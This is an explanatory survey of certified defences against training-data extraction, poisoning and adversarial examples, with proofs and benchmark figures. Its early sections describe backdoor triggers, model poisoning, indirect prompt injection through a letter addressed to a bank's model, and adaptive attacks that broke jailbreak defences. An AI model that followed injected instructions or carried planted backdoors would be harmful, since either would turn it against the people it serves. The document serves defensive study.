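# Certified defences against training-data extraction and model manipulation

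## What does a certified defence promise?

A certified defence protects a machine-learning system and comes with a mathematical proof, called a certificate, that no attack within a stated set can succeed, or that the chance of success stays below a stated number. Most defences in use have only weaker evidence behind them, because their designers tried a number of attacks and reported how often these failed. Work on certificates addresses two problems that researchers have mostly studied separately. One is manipulation, where an attacker changes what a model does by tampering with its inputs, training data or parameters. The other is training-data extraction, where an attacker recovers text or images from the training set by querying or inspecting the finished model.

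### Where an attacker can act

Suppose a bank obtains a language model from another company and fine-tunes it (continues its training) on several years of customer letters, which contain names, account numbers and complaints. The finished model sorts incoming letters, drafts replies and can call tools, meaning other software, for instance to look up an account or book a refund. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks partly by what the attacker controls. At the bank, an attacker could control four things.

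When a bank trains a model on messages it receives, anyone can add text to the training set by writing to the bank. Poisoning means inserting, deleting or altering training examples to change what the model does. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as an odd phrase that makes the model book a refund. To use a backdoor planted through the training data, the attacker needs access to both the training set and the input that carries the trigger.

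The attacker may also gain access to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour. NIST calls changing them directly "model poisoning". The bank did not train the original model, so the supplier or anyone who handled the file before it reached the bank could have changed the weights.

Attackers can also target the input. In an evasion attack, the attacker makes a small change to an input, producing an adversarial example that the model gets wrong. Swapping a few words in a fraud report, for example, might make the model sort it into a pile that nobody reads. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the attacker supplies text that overrides the bank's instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker is the one using the model, and indirect if the hostile text is in a document that the model processes, such as a letter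 containing a sentence addressed to the model. A jailbreak is a direct attack that aims to get past restrictions on what the model may produce. NIST attributes much of this weakness to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.

Finally, an attacker who can only query the finished model may still learn about the letters. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training set, which here could reveal that a particular person had complained to the bank. Training-data extraction recovers the text itself.

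### Why tests do not settle the matter

Defences often withstand their developers' own attacks but fail against other people's. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Such evaluations typically replay a fixed list of known hostile prompts or run a general-purpose search with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, used ample computing power, and held a public contest with more than 500 participants. Their success rate exceeded 90% against most of the twelve defences.

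These rates show that a reported rate near zero had revealed little about how a defence would fare against a determined attacker. They can't be used to rank the defences because, according to the paper, the benchmarks differed from case to case. Even a strong automated test can miss attacks that people find. On a subset of cases attempted by both an automated search and the human contestants, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans collectively succeeded every time, so a designer who had run only the search would have judged almost a third of those cases safe.

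This pattern is older than language models. For a decade researchers have published defences for image classifiers, often at leading conferences, and variants of simple, known attacks have broken them. Nasr and colleagues list similar histories for defences against poisoning, backdoors and membership inference. A successful attack proves that a defence is broken, but a failed attack shows only that one attempt failed, so the best an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it.

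Testing is still useful. Adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly generates new attacks against the model and trains it on them, has given image classifiers real robustness to the kind of attack used in training. NIST also notes that testing before release can block many routes of attack and make the remaining ones harder. But it does not rule an attack out, which matters for the bank because its model can move money.

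Cryptographers faced this difficulty long ago and define security against all attackers who satisfy certain assumptions, such as limited computing power. NIST observes that the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack comparable security proofs. In *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, Delattre and Cao (2025) present certification as a possible way out of what they call a cat-and-mouse game between attack and defence.

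### The parts of a certificate

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, gives a formal definition for classifiers, and the parts of this definition recur in nearly every certificate. Let F be the classifier, x₀ an input and y₀ its correct label. The attacker may replace x₀ with any x within distance r of it. A verifier is an algorithm that takes F, x₀, y₀ and r and returns either "certified" or "not verified". If some x within distance r has F(x) ≠ y₀, the verifier must return "not verified", either always or with probability at least 1 − α.

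F is the protected procedure that the proof covers. It can be a model alone, a whole training algorithm, or, in randomised smoothing, a model plus a vote over its outputs on many randomly altered copies of the input. A proof about the vote does not carry over to the model alone, so the bank has no certificate if it skips the vote to save time.

The threat set is the set of permitted x. For images, it is usually every image within a given distance of the original, measured in pixel values. For the bank, it might be every letter that differs from the original in at most three words. For poisoning, it could be every training set that differs from the real one in at most ten letters. The property is what must stay true for every x in the threat set, in this case that the label remains y₀.

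The claim then holds for every member of the threat set, whereas a test covers only the members it tries. There are about 1.3 million ways to pick three positions in a 200-word letter, and with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that gives more than 10¹⁸ altered letters. No one can test each of them, but a proof can cover them all at once. Li and colleagues describe the task as finding the minimum margin over the threat set, where the margin is the correct label's score minus a rival label's score. If this minimum is above zero for every rival, no permitted change can flip the answer. The proof does not need the exact minimum, since any lower bound above zero is enough.

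The last part is α, the probability of error. Some methods are deterministic and have α = 0. Others estimate a quantity by random sampling, and the estimate can be wrong if the sample is unrepresentative. With α = 0.001, an input that an attack can break has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a false certificate each time the verifier runs. This probability comes from the verifier's random draws and is not the share of attacks that succeed. A bank that certifies 1,000 letters this way should allow for up to one false certificate on average.

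### Sound, complete, and the gap between proof and measurement

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that an attack in the threat set can break, or does so with probability at most α. It is complete if it also certifies every input that no such attack can break, so that "not verified" always means a successful attack exists. A certificate is worthless without soundness. Completeness is desirable but usually takes too much computation. Li and colleagues note that complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, which in practice means running times that increase steeply as networks grow. Methods for larger networks therefore solve an easier problem that gives a cautious lower bound on the margin. If the true minimum margin for a letter is 0.2 but the bound is −0.1, the letter gets no certificate even though no attack can succeed.

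Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true safe distance on every network. So when an incomplete method fails to verify an input, the input may be vulnerable, or the method's bound may be too loose.

The certified radius of an input is the largest change for which a method has proved that the property holds. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that the method certifies at that radius.

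Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy measured under real attacks is an upper bound. If the bank's model sorts 900 of 1,000 test letters correctly, attackers find three-word changes that break 200 of these, and a sound deterministic verifier certifies 550, then robust accuracy is between 55% and 70%. Published figures are therefore awkward to compare, since a defence with 55% certified accuracy may well be stronger than one with 90% accuracy under attack. A missing certificate is also not in itself evidence of weakness. Li and colleagues report that, on networks small enough for complete verification, models with strong empirical defences can be highly robust even though most incomplete methods cannot show it.

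### When the guarantee concerns probabilities

The certificates above guarantee that an output does not change. This works for a classifier that gives one label per letter, but much less well for training, which is normally random, so two runs on the same letters produce different models. For training, the useful guarantee is that the probability distribution over outcomes hardly changes when the data change.

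Differential privacy is the standard guarantee of this form. It starts from neighbouring datasets, meaning two datasets D and D′ of which one contains a single extra unit of data, for the moment one letter. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours (in either order) and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The outcome here is the finished model. S could be the set of all models that print a certain account number in reply to a certain query. Because the inequality holds for every S, it holds for every test that an attacker might run on the model, including tests that nobody has invented yet. When δ = 0 the guarantee is "pure". Otherwise δ is a small allowance on top of the factor e^ε. Take an outcome that has a probability of 1% if the letter is absent, and let δ be 0.00001:

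- With ε = 1, its probability if the letter is present is at most 2.718 × 1% + 0.001%, or about 2.72%.
- With ε = 8, the bound is 2,981 × 1% + 0.001%, which is far above 100% and so excludes nothing.

Applying the inequality to the opposite outcome improves the second figure only to 99.97%. Saying that a system "has differential privacy" therefore means little without the value of ε, which can be large. NIST gives ε = 19.61 for the 2020 US Census release, and e^19.61 is about 330 million.

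*An information theorist’s tour of differential privacy* (2025) puts the same guarantee in terms of an attacker's mistakes. Someone inspects the model and guesses whether the letter was in the training set. A false alarm is a guess of "in" when the letter was out, and a missed detection is the reverse. Differential privacy then amounts to two inequalities that every guessing rule must obey:

P(false alarm) + e^ε · P(missed detection) ≥ 1 − δ

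e^ε · P(false alarm) + P(missed detection) ≥ 1 − δ

The second is a certificate against membership inference. It follows directly from the definition if S is the set of models that lead the attacker to guess "in". With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attacker has at most a 2.72% chance of detecting a letter that was in the data, the same figure as before.

The privacy unit, meaning what counts as one record, matters as much as ε. If the unit is a letter and a customer wrote ten of them, that customer gets only the weaker guarantee of group privacy. ε grows from 1 to 10, the factor e^ε grows from about 2.7 to about 22,000, and δ grows too. Claims that omit such details are a problem in practice. NIST's announcement of its guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees gives the example of a vendor who promises that re-identifying anyone in a database will be impossible.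 Differential privacy guarantees this only if ε and δ are both zero, which means the output does not depend on the data at all.

### Where the proof stops

A certificate for three replaced words gives no assurance about four, or about a sentence that the attacker adds at the end. The designer chooses the threat set, and no theorem can show that real attackers will respect it. For images, a small distance in pixel values at least captures changes that people would not notice. Delattre and Cao point out that for prompts there is no clear notion of a small change, and an attacker need not keep to any budget. A guarantee is also specific to the attacker's aim. Differential privacy protects the training data, so it offers no guarantee against model extraction, the theft of the model through queries. An attacker who can alter the source code, for example the random number generator, may invalidate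 a proof's assumptions without changing anything that the proof covers.

A certificate also doesn't show that the certified answer is right. The definition in Li and colleagues includes the correct label, but researchers can use it in that form only on test sets whose labels they know. A new letter arriving at the bank has no label, so the verifier can only check that the model's own answer is stable. A fraud report that the model files under "change of address" can have a large certified radius. A classifier that labels every letter a complaint is robust to every alteration of its input. Similarly, a training procedure that ignores the letters is perfectly private, with ε and δ both zero.

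## How can a prediction be proved stable when its input is altered?

A linear classifier is easy to certify. It multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and answers according to the sign of the total. Its decision boundary is flat, so the distance from an input x to the nearest input with a different answer is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where w holds the weights and b is the constant. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 2), the total is 12 and the distance is 12/5 = 2.4, so no change shorter than 2.4 can alter the answer. A neural network's boundary bends in too many places for such a formula. Researchers instead take a vote over the network's answers to noisy copies of the input, compute conservative bounds on the values at each step of the network's arithmetic, or build networks whose output can change only slowly as the input changes.

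Most of this work concerns images, represented as lists of pixel values scaled here from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 norm of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one value. An ℓ2 change of 1 could move one value across its whole range of 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. The standard tests are CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 3,072 values each, and ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes that are usually given to the network as 150,528 values each.

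### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier f, however large. It defines a new classifier g, which answers with the class that f is most likely to return when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ disturbs every value of the input. Nobody can compute that class exactly for a neural network, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, estimate it:

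1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent class, A, as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns A.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound pA on the true probability of A. The bound is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If pA is above one half, return A with a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

If pB is an upper bound on the probability of every other class, then g returns A for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

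R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. A standard Gaussian variable falls below 2.33 with probability 0.99, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. In practice Cohen and colleagues set pB = 1 − pA, which shortens the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

The proof uses only one fact about f, namely that it returns A for at least a share pA of the noisy copies of x. Suppose the attacker moves x by δ. The noisy copies now scatter around x + δ, and points that lie far out in the direction of δ become more likely than before. The most damaging f that is consistent with the known fact therefore gives A's rival exactly those points, meaning the 1% of the old distribution that lies furthest along δ. The argument follows the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about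 the best test for telling two distributions apart, and it shows that no other arrangement costs A more votes. This worst f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so its behaviour is easy to calculate. After the move, A's share of the votes is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, A keeps at least 91% of the votes after a move of 0.5, 63% after a move of 1.0, and 50% at 1.16, where the certificate ends. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is the largest that can be certified from the vote shares alone. For any larger δ, some f has the same vote shares at x but a different winner at x + δ.

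In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) had already certified a large ImageNet network by treating an image as a database and its pixels as the records. If a noisy scoring procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to changes of a given size, such a change can lower the leading label's expected score, or raise a rival's, only by a factor of about e^ε. The predicted label therefore cannot change if its expected score exceeds e^(2ε) times the best rival's, plus (1 + e^ε)δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, it must lead by a factor of 7.4, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 pass. The noise is added at prediction time and does not protect the privacy of the training data. Cohen and colleagues get a much larger radius from the same votes, but researchers still use the link between differential privacy and robustness, and they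 now also smooth over altered training sets and prompts.

### What sampling costs

Even if f returned A for every possible input, a finite sample could not prove it. If the true probability of A were p, all n copies would vote for A with probability pⁿ, so a unanimous vote rules out only those values of p for which pⁿ is below α. The lower bound on p is then α^(1/n), and the radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, this cap is 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000, 1.60 with 10,000 and 1.91 with 100,000, so using a thousand times as many copies makes the cap only about two and a half times as large.

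On a 2019 graphics card, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Predicting the class of an ImageNet image without certifying a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure abstained on 12% of the images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can exploit these abstentions with a change just inside the certified radius, which may leave A with only slightly more than half of the votes, so that a small sample cannot establish a winner. The answer never becomes wrong, but if the bank sorted scanned letters this way, the attacker could stop it from sorting some of them.

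Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, object that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more samples. This looks less serious than they suggest, because under the formula for the cap, when all copies agree, cutting the chance from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the samples needed for the same radius. Their complaint about computation is harder to answer. Each image needs thousands or tens of thousands of runs, so most published evaluations cover at most 1,000 test images.

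### Following the arithmetic

Bound propagation needs no noise, but it does need access to the network's weights. Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons h₁ and h₂, and an output m, the margin by which the correct label leads its rival:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂.

Both neurons are ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The original input is x = 0, where the margin is 1.5, and the attacker may choose any x from −1 to 1.

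Interval bound propagation passes this range through the network one layer at a time. Each hidden neuron can take values from 0 to 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. Because this bound is below zero, the method cannot certify the input. Yet no attack can succeed, because m equals 1.5 − |x|, which never falls below 0.5 over this range. The interval calculation allows both neurons to equal 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. The largest radius that intervals alone can certify here is just under 0.75, half the true value.

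Branch and bound removes the error by splitting the problem. If x lies between 0 and 1, h₂ is zero and the margin is at least 0.5. If x lies between −1 and 0, h₁ is zero and the margin is again at least 0.5. Both halves pass, so the whole range passes. But each neuron whose input can have either sign may double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons could produce more than 10¹⁵.

Linear bound propagation often makes splitting unnecessary because it tracks how each neuron depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 1 and the margin is at least 0.5 without any splitting. In deep networks the linear bounds are somewhat loose at each layer, and verifiers split only where the remaining looseness prevents a proof. The tool α,β-CROWN, which runs on graphics processors, also adjusts the slopes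 of the lines to make the final bound as tight as possible. It won the latest annual contest for such software, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

The bounds are usually too loose to prove a prediction stable if the network wasn't trained for verification. Certified training includes an interval bound on the worst-case loss in the training objective, which pushes the network towards weights that give tight bounds.

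### Networks that change slowly

A function is K-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d moves its output by at most K·d. If a two-class network classifies inputs by the sign of f(x), and f is K-Lipschitz, no change to x smaller than |f(x)|/K can flip the prediction. This bound is called the certified radius, and it equals 0.8 when f(x) = 0.8 and K = 1. Computing it takes a single run of the network, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of this work.

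Finding a small K is difficult. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid bound, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each give K = 1,024, and the radius of 0.8 shrinks to less than 0.001. Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length, so that each layer has a constant of exactly 1. Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to take a lot of computation. LipNeXt, the network by Hu and colleagues, updates them in small steps that preserve orthogonality almost exactly, and corrects the accumulated error after each pass through the data. To exchange information between neighbouring parts of the image, it shifts some of its values sideways by one position, which also preserves length. This design let Hu and colleagues train networks with one and two billion parameters, when most earlier ones had at most 32 million.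 They avoided attention, which transformers such as the bank's language model use throughout to relate distant parts of an input, because it has no straightforward Lipschitz bound.

Smoothing is related to this method because it also gives a Lipschitz bound. If p(x) is the probability that f returns A for a noisy copy of x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. This bound comes from the added noise, whereas an orthogonal network has its bound built in.

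### How much accuracy survives

These are among the highest certified accuracies from 2026, all with deterministic certificates:

| Source | Data | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
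| Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The results are hard to compare directly because they use different norms. An ℓ∞ change of 2/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 0.43, so the ℓ2 radius of 0.42 covers almost all the changes that the ℓ∞ bound allows, and many that it excludes. The lower figure of 55.8% may therefore be the stronger result.

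For Hu and colleagues, a larger network improved certified accuracy only when it also trained on extra data. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. The scores in the table come from a larger network that also trained on synthetic images. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues had to train a separate network for each radius, and clean accuracy was 16 points lower for the radius 1 network than for the 36/255 network.

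These networks provide deterministic certificates with little computation, but they still trail smoothing in accuracy at large radii on ImageNet. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues had already certified 37% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1, with 57% clean accuracy. They tested only 500 images and accepted a 0.1% chance of error on each, but neither explains smoothing's lead of almost 15 points at this radius.

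For the ℓ1 norm, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for an earlier smoothing method. The new method calculates the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network around each input. This calculation proves something about the real network only if it also accounts for the approximation error, so ranking this figure with the others would be premature.

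### How large a network can verifiers handle?

By 2019 complete verifiers had handled networks with at most about 100,000 activations (a network's intermediate values). The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its test properties. These covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. However, 18 selected properties give little information about certified accuracy, and the number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify.

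The competition's vision transformers had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and the permitted ℓ∞ change was only 1/255. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed this benchmark and kept only cases in which a standard attack had failed and a simple verifier had found no proof. α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of them within 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 cases, but the benchmark is badly suited to catching false proofs because the selection had removed nearly all cases with known attacks.

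Verification can also become the bottleneck for networks that are easy to train. For the ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Ladner and colleagues list a wider version of the network in the table, with clean accuracy of 85.4% and certified accuracy of 60.3%. Its certified accuracy is lower than the narrower network's, but these figures don't show which network is more robust. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of the images for the wide network and 6.6% for the narrow one. True robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the narrow one.

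### Distances that miss the meaning

A small ball around an image is a poor model of what an attacker might do. Lowering every pixel value in an ImageNet photograph by 10 levels is barely visible to a person but moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 15, far beyond any radius in the table. The ball can also contain changes that should alter the answer. In a coarse greyscale scan of a letter to a bank, the decimal point in an amount might be a single dark pixel, and erasing it moves the image by at most 1. A model with a certified radius above 1 would have to give the same answer for both amounts.

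Several benchmarks in the competition use more meaningful threat sets but support narrower claims. One covers camera movements, but the examples given are a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. For another, the designers generated misspellings and rewordings of each sentence, converted each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around them. The verifier then had to prove that a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A counterexample in the box need not correspond to any real sentence, and a rewording that the designers did not generate may lie outside the box.

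Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which obscures the image as well as the attack. In the ImageNet experiments by Cohen and colleagues, clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

The ℓ∞ radius that Gaussian noise can certify shrinks as the input's dimension grows. The vote shares certify exactly an ℓ2 ball, whose radius is R. An attacker who may change each of d values by r can produce a total ℓ2 change of r√d, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is only R/√d. The radius of 1.16 from the earlier example becomes 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.8/255 on ImageNet, where it is less than one level of brightness. Even with σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies in full agreement, the ImageNet radius is at most 2.5/255. Other noise distributions do not remove this limit.

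Cohen and colleagues point out that neighbouring pixels in a high-resolution image carry much the same information, so the image stays recognisable under stronger noise and σ can grow with the resolution. If the tolerable σ grows in proportion to √d, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same as resolution increases, but it remains small.

### When rounding breaks the proof

The theorems above assume exact real numbers, but computers round to a limited number of digits. When a computer adds noise to a value and rounds the sum, the set of possible results depends slightly on the original value. A base classifier can therefore behave differently for two inputs whose noisy copies should be almost indistinguishable. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) used this weakness to construct a simple case in which smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial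 example lies at a distance of 0.8. They also used it to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10.

Voráček and Hein's repair applies to quantised inputs, such as ordinary images whose pixels have 256 possible levels. It runs at essentially the same speed as the unsound method and assumes only a source of unbiased random bits. For the image classifiers they tested, the sound certificates were very similar to the unsound ones, so the flaw seems to have had little effect on ordinary networks. However, someone who supplies both a model and its certificate could exploit the flaw deliberately.

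Deterministic methods have the same weakness. A matrix in a computer's memory is orthogonal only up to rounding error, so a strict Lipschitz certificate must allow for a constant slightly above 1. Many verifiers model the network with real numbers, but the deployed network computes with rounded ones, and its label may differ from the verified one when the margin is tiny. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the altered input to satisfy the limits exactly. They gave full points to counterexamples whose output missed its condition by at most 0.0001, but did not use these to overrule another tool's proof.

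Ordinary programming errors are a further risk. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof scores as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of requiring verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

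## How many poisoned training examples can a model be proved to withstand?

If the bank trains one large model on all its letters, nobody has a practical way to prove that a few hostile letters among them cannot change a given answer. Researchers have tried to get round this either by splitting the training data so that each letter can influence only a small part of the system, or by calculating bounds on everything an ordinary training run could do with altered data. In most of this work, the threat set contains every training set the attacker can produce by inserting or deleting at most k examples.

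### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into disjoint shards:

1. A fixed rule turns each training example into a shard number. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides by the number of shards and takes the remainder.
2. A separate model trains on each shard.
3. To classify an input, every model votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. In a tie, the label that comes first in a fixed order wins.

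The rule that assigns examples to shards must depend only on the example itself. If the bank assigned letters to shards in turn as they arrived, one inserted letter would push every later letter into a different shard and could change every model. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same shard always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples within each shard and fix the seed of the random number generator.

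If the attacker inserts one letter, the rule sends it to one shard. The other shards keep the same contents, so their models and votes stay the same. Deleting a letter also affects only one shard, so k insertions or deletions can alter at most k votes. Each altered vote narrows the gap between the winner and a rival by at most two, because the winner may lose a vote and the rival may gain it. A gap of at least 2k + 1 therefore leaves the winner ahead after any k changes.

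Suppose there are 100 shards, and 70 models vote for "complaint", 20 for "change of address" and 10 for other labels. The gap is 50 votes, so the largest k that satisfies 2k + 1 ≤ 50 is 24. After the worst 24 changes, "complaint" still leads by 46 votes to 44. A 25th change could tie the vote at 45 each, and the order of the labels would then decide the winner.

The proof holds whatever the hostile letters contain and whatever type of model is used. It allows for an attacker who knows the sharding rule, places each letter in a different shard and completely controls that shard's model with it. Real attackers will often need more letters than this one would. Rewriting an existing letter counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so the certificate in the example covers 24 inserted letters or 12 rewritten ones.

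### Why the bank needs no clean data

The bank's files may already contain hostile letters. The bank has no clean copy to compare them with, but it doesn't need one, because the distance between two training sets is the same in both directions. If an attacker turned the clean set into the bank's set with 24 changes, 24 changes would also restore the clean set.

The bank can therefore train on the letters it has and count the votes, without finding the hostile letters. With a gap of 50, every training set within 24 changes of the bank's gives the same answer. That includes the unknown clean set if the attacker made no more than 24 changes, which the bank has to assume.

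If all 100 models start from the same pretrained model, the certificate covers only the letters that the bank adds, because a backdoor in the supplier's weights would affect every model in the vote.

### What small shards cost

A vote can certify at most about half as many changes as there are shards, so certifying more changes requires more shards, which leaves each model less data to learn from. When Levine and Feizi split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into 50 shards of about 1,000 each, their models were right 56% of the time on average, and the vote was right 70% of the time. The vote's accuracy fell to 56% with 250 shards and 45% with 1,000. For comparison, the large orthogonal network described earlier reached 92.7% on clean CIFAR-10 images, although it also trained on synthetic data.

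With 50 shards, the vote certified correct answers for at least half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions. With 250 shards, it did so against only five insertions or deletions, because so many answers were wrong even without poisoning.

Certificates are much larger when a model can learn the task from a few examples. Levine and Feizi split MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits into 3,000 shards of about 20 images each. The vote was still 93% accurate, and it certified at least half of the test images against 509 changes to the training set.

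Assuming that the attacker can change only labels also helps, because every model can then safely learn general features from all the images and use its own shard only for the labels. With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy to 89%, and the vote certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels.

### Getting more from the same votes

The certificate above assumes that every hostile example moves one vote from the winner to the rival. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces finite aggregation, which makes this worst case less severe by using each example to train several models. In one version, the method splits the training set into 1,600 parts and trains 1,600 models, each on 32 of the parts. Each model still trains on one fiftieth of the data, as with 50 shards, and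 each example is used in 32 models.

Some of these 32 models will already vote for the rival, so the attacker gains nothing by corrupting them. Suppose 70% of all models vote for the winner and 20% for the rival. With 50 disjoint shards, each change can narrow this 0.5 gap by at most 2/50, so the certificate covers 12 changes. If every example reached a representative mix of models, each change could narrow the gap by only 1.5/50, and the certificate would cover 16.

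Wang and colleagues report these results on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Models trained | Clean accuracy | Certified at 10 changes | At 20 changes | At 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disjoint shards | 50 | 70.2% | 46.4% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Finite aggregation, 1/50 of the data per model | 1,600 | 70.4% | 50.3% | 19.9% | 0% |
| 250 disjoint shards | 250 | 55.8% | 44.3% | 34.0% | 13.6% |
| Finite aggregation, 1/250 of the data per model | 4,000 | 55.9% | 46.5% | 37.6% | 15.8% |

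The zeros appear because the vote is too small to certify 50 changes when each model sees a fiftieth of the data. Finite aggregation doesn't reduce accuracy, but it requires 16 or 32 times as many models for a gain of at most four percentage points. With a fiftieth of the data per model, it adds almost nothing at 20 changes, because only nearly unanimous votes can withstand that many, and in those votes hardly any models already favour the rival.

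A plain vote also ignores a model's scores for the two leading labels if it scores a third label highest. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses those scores by adding a second round. The first vote selects the top two labels, and every model then votes for whichever of these it scores higher. If all ten models that chose other labels in the bank's example score "complaint" above "change of address", the second round ends 80 to 20. That gap would certify 29 changes instead of 24. However, the attacker can now also try to knock "complaint" out in the first round or lift a third label into the second, so the certificate must be based on whichever attack needs the fewest changes.

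Adding a run-off to finite aggregation raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 4.7 percentage points, sometimes with a slight loss of clean accuracy. In some cases, a run-off among models trained on disjoint shards beat finite aggregation while using about 32 times less training. Rezaei and colleagues also improved the individual models by training them more. With a run-off, these improved models beat finite aggregation by as much as 27 points in some settings, so the best results are higher than those in the table above.

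Bagging, an older method, trains each model on a random sample of the training set. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved a certificate for it using the Neyman–Pearson argument that underlies randomised smoothing. If each model draws m examples from a training set of n, with repeats allowed, the probability that it draws none of the r altered examples is (1 − r/n)^m. For MNIST with m = 100 and r = 100, this is 84.6%. The other 15.4% of models might all switch their votes from the winning label to a rival, so the winning label needs a lead of more than 30.8 percentage points. Using 1,000 models, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of MNIST test images against 100 altered, inserted or deleted training examples.

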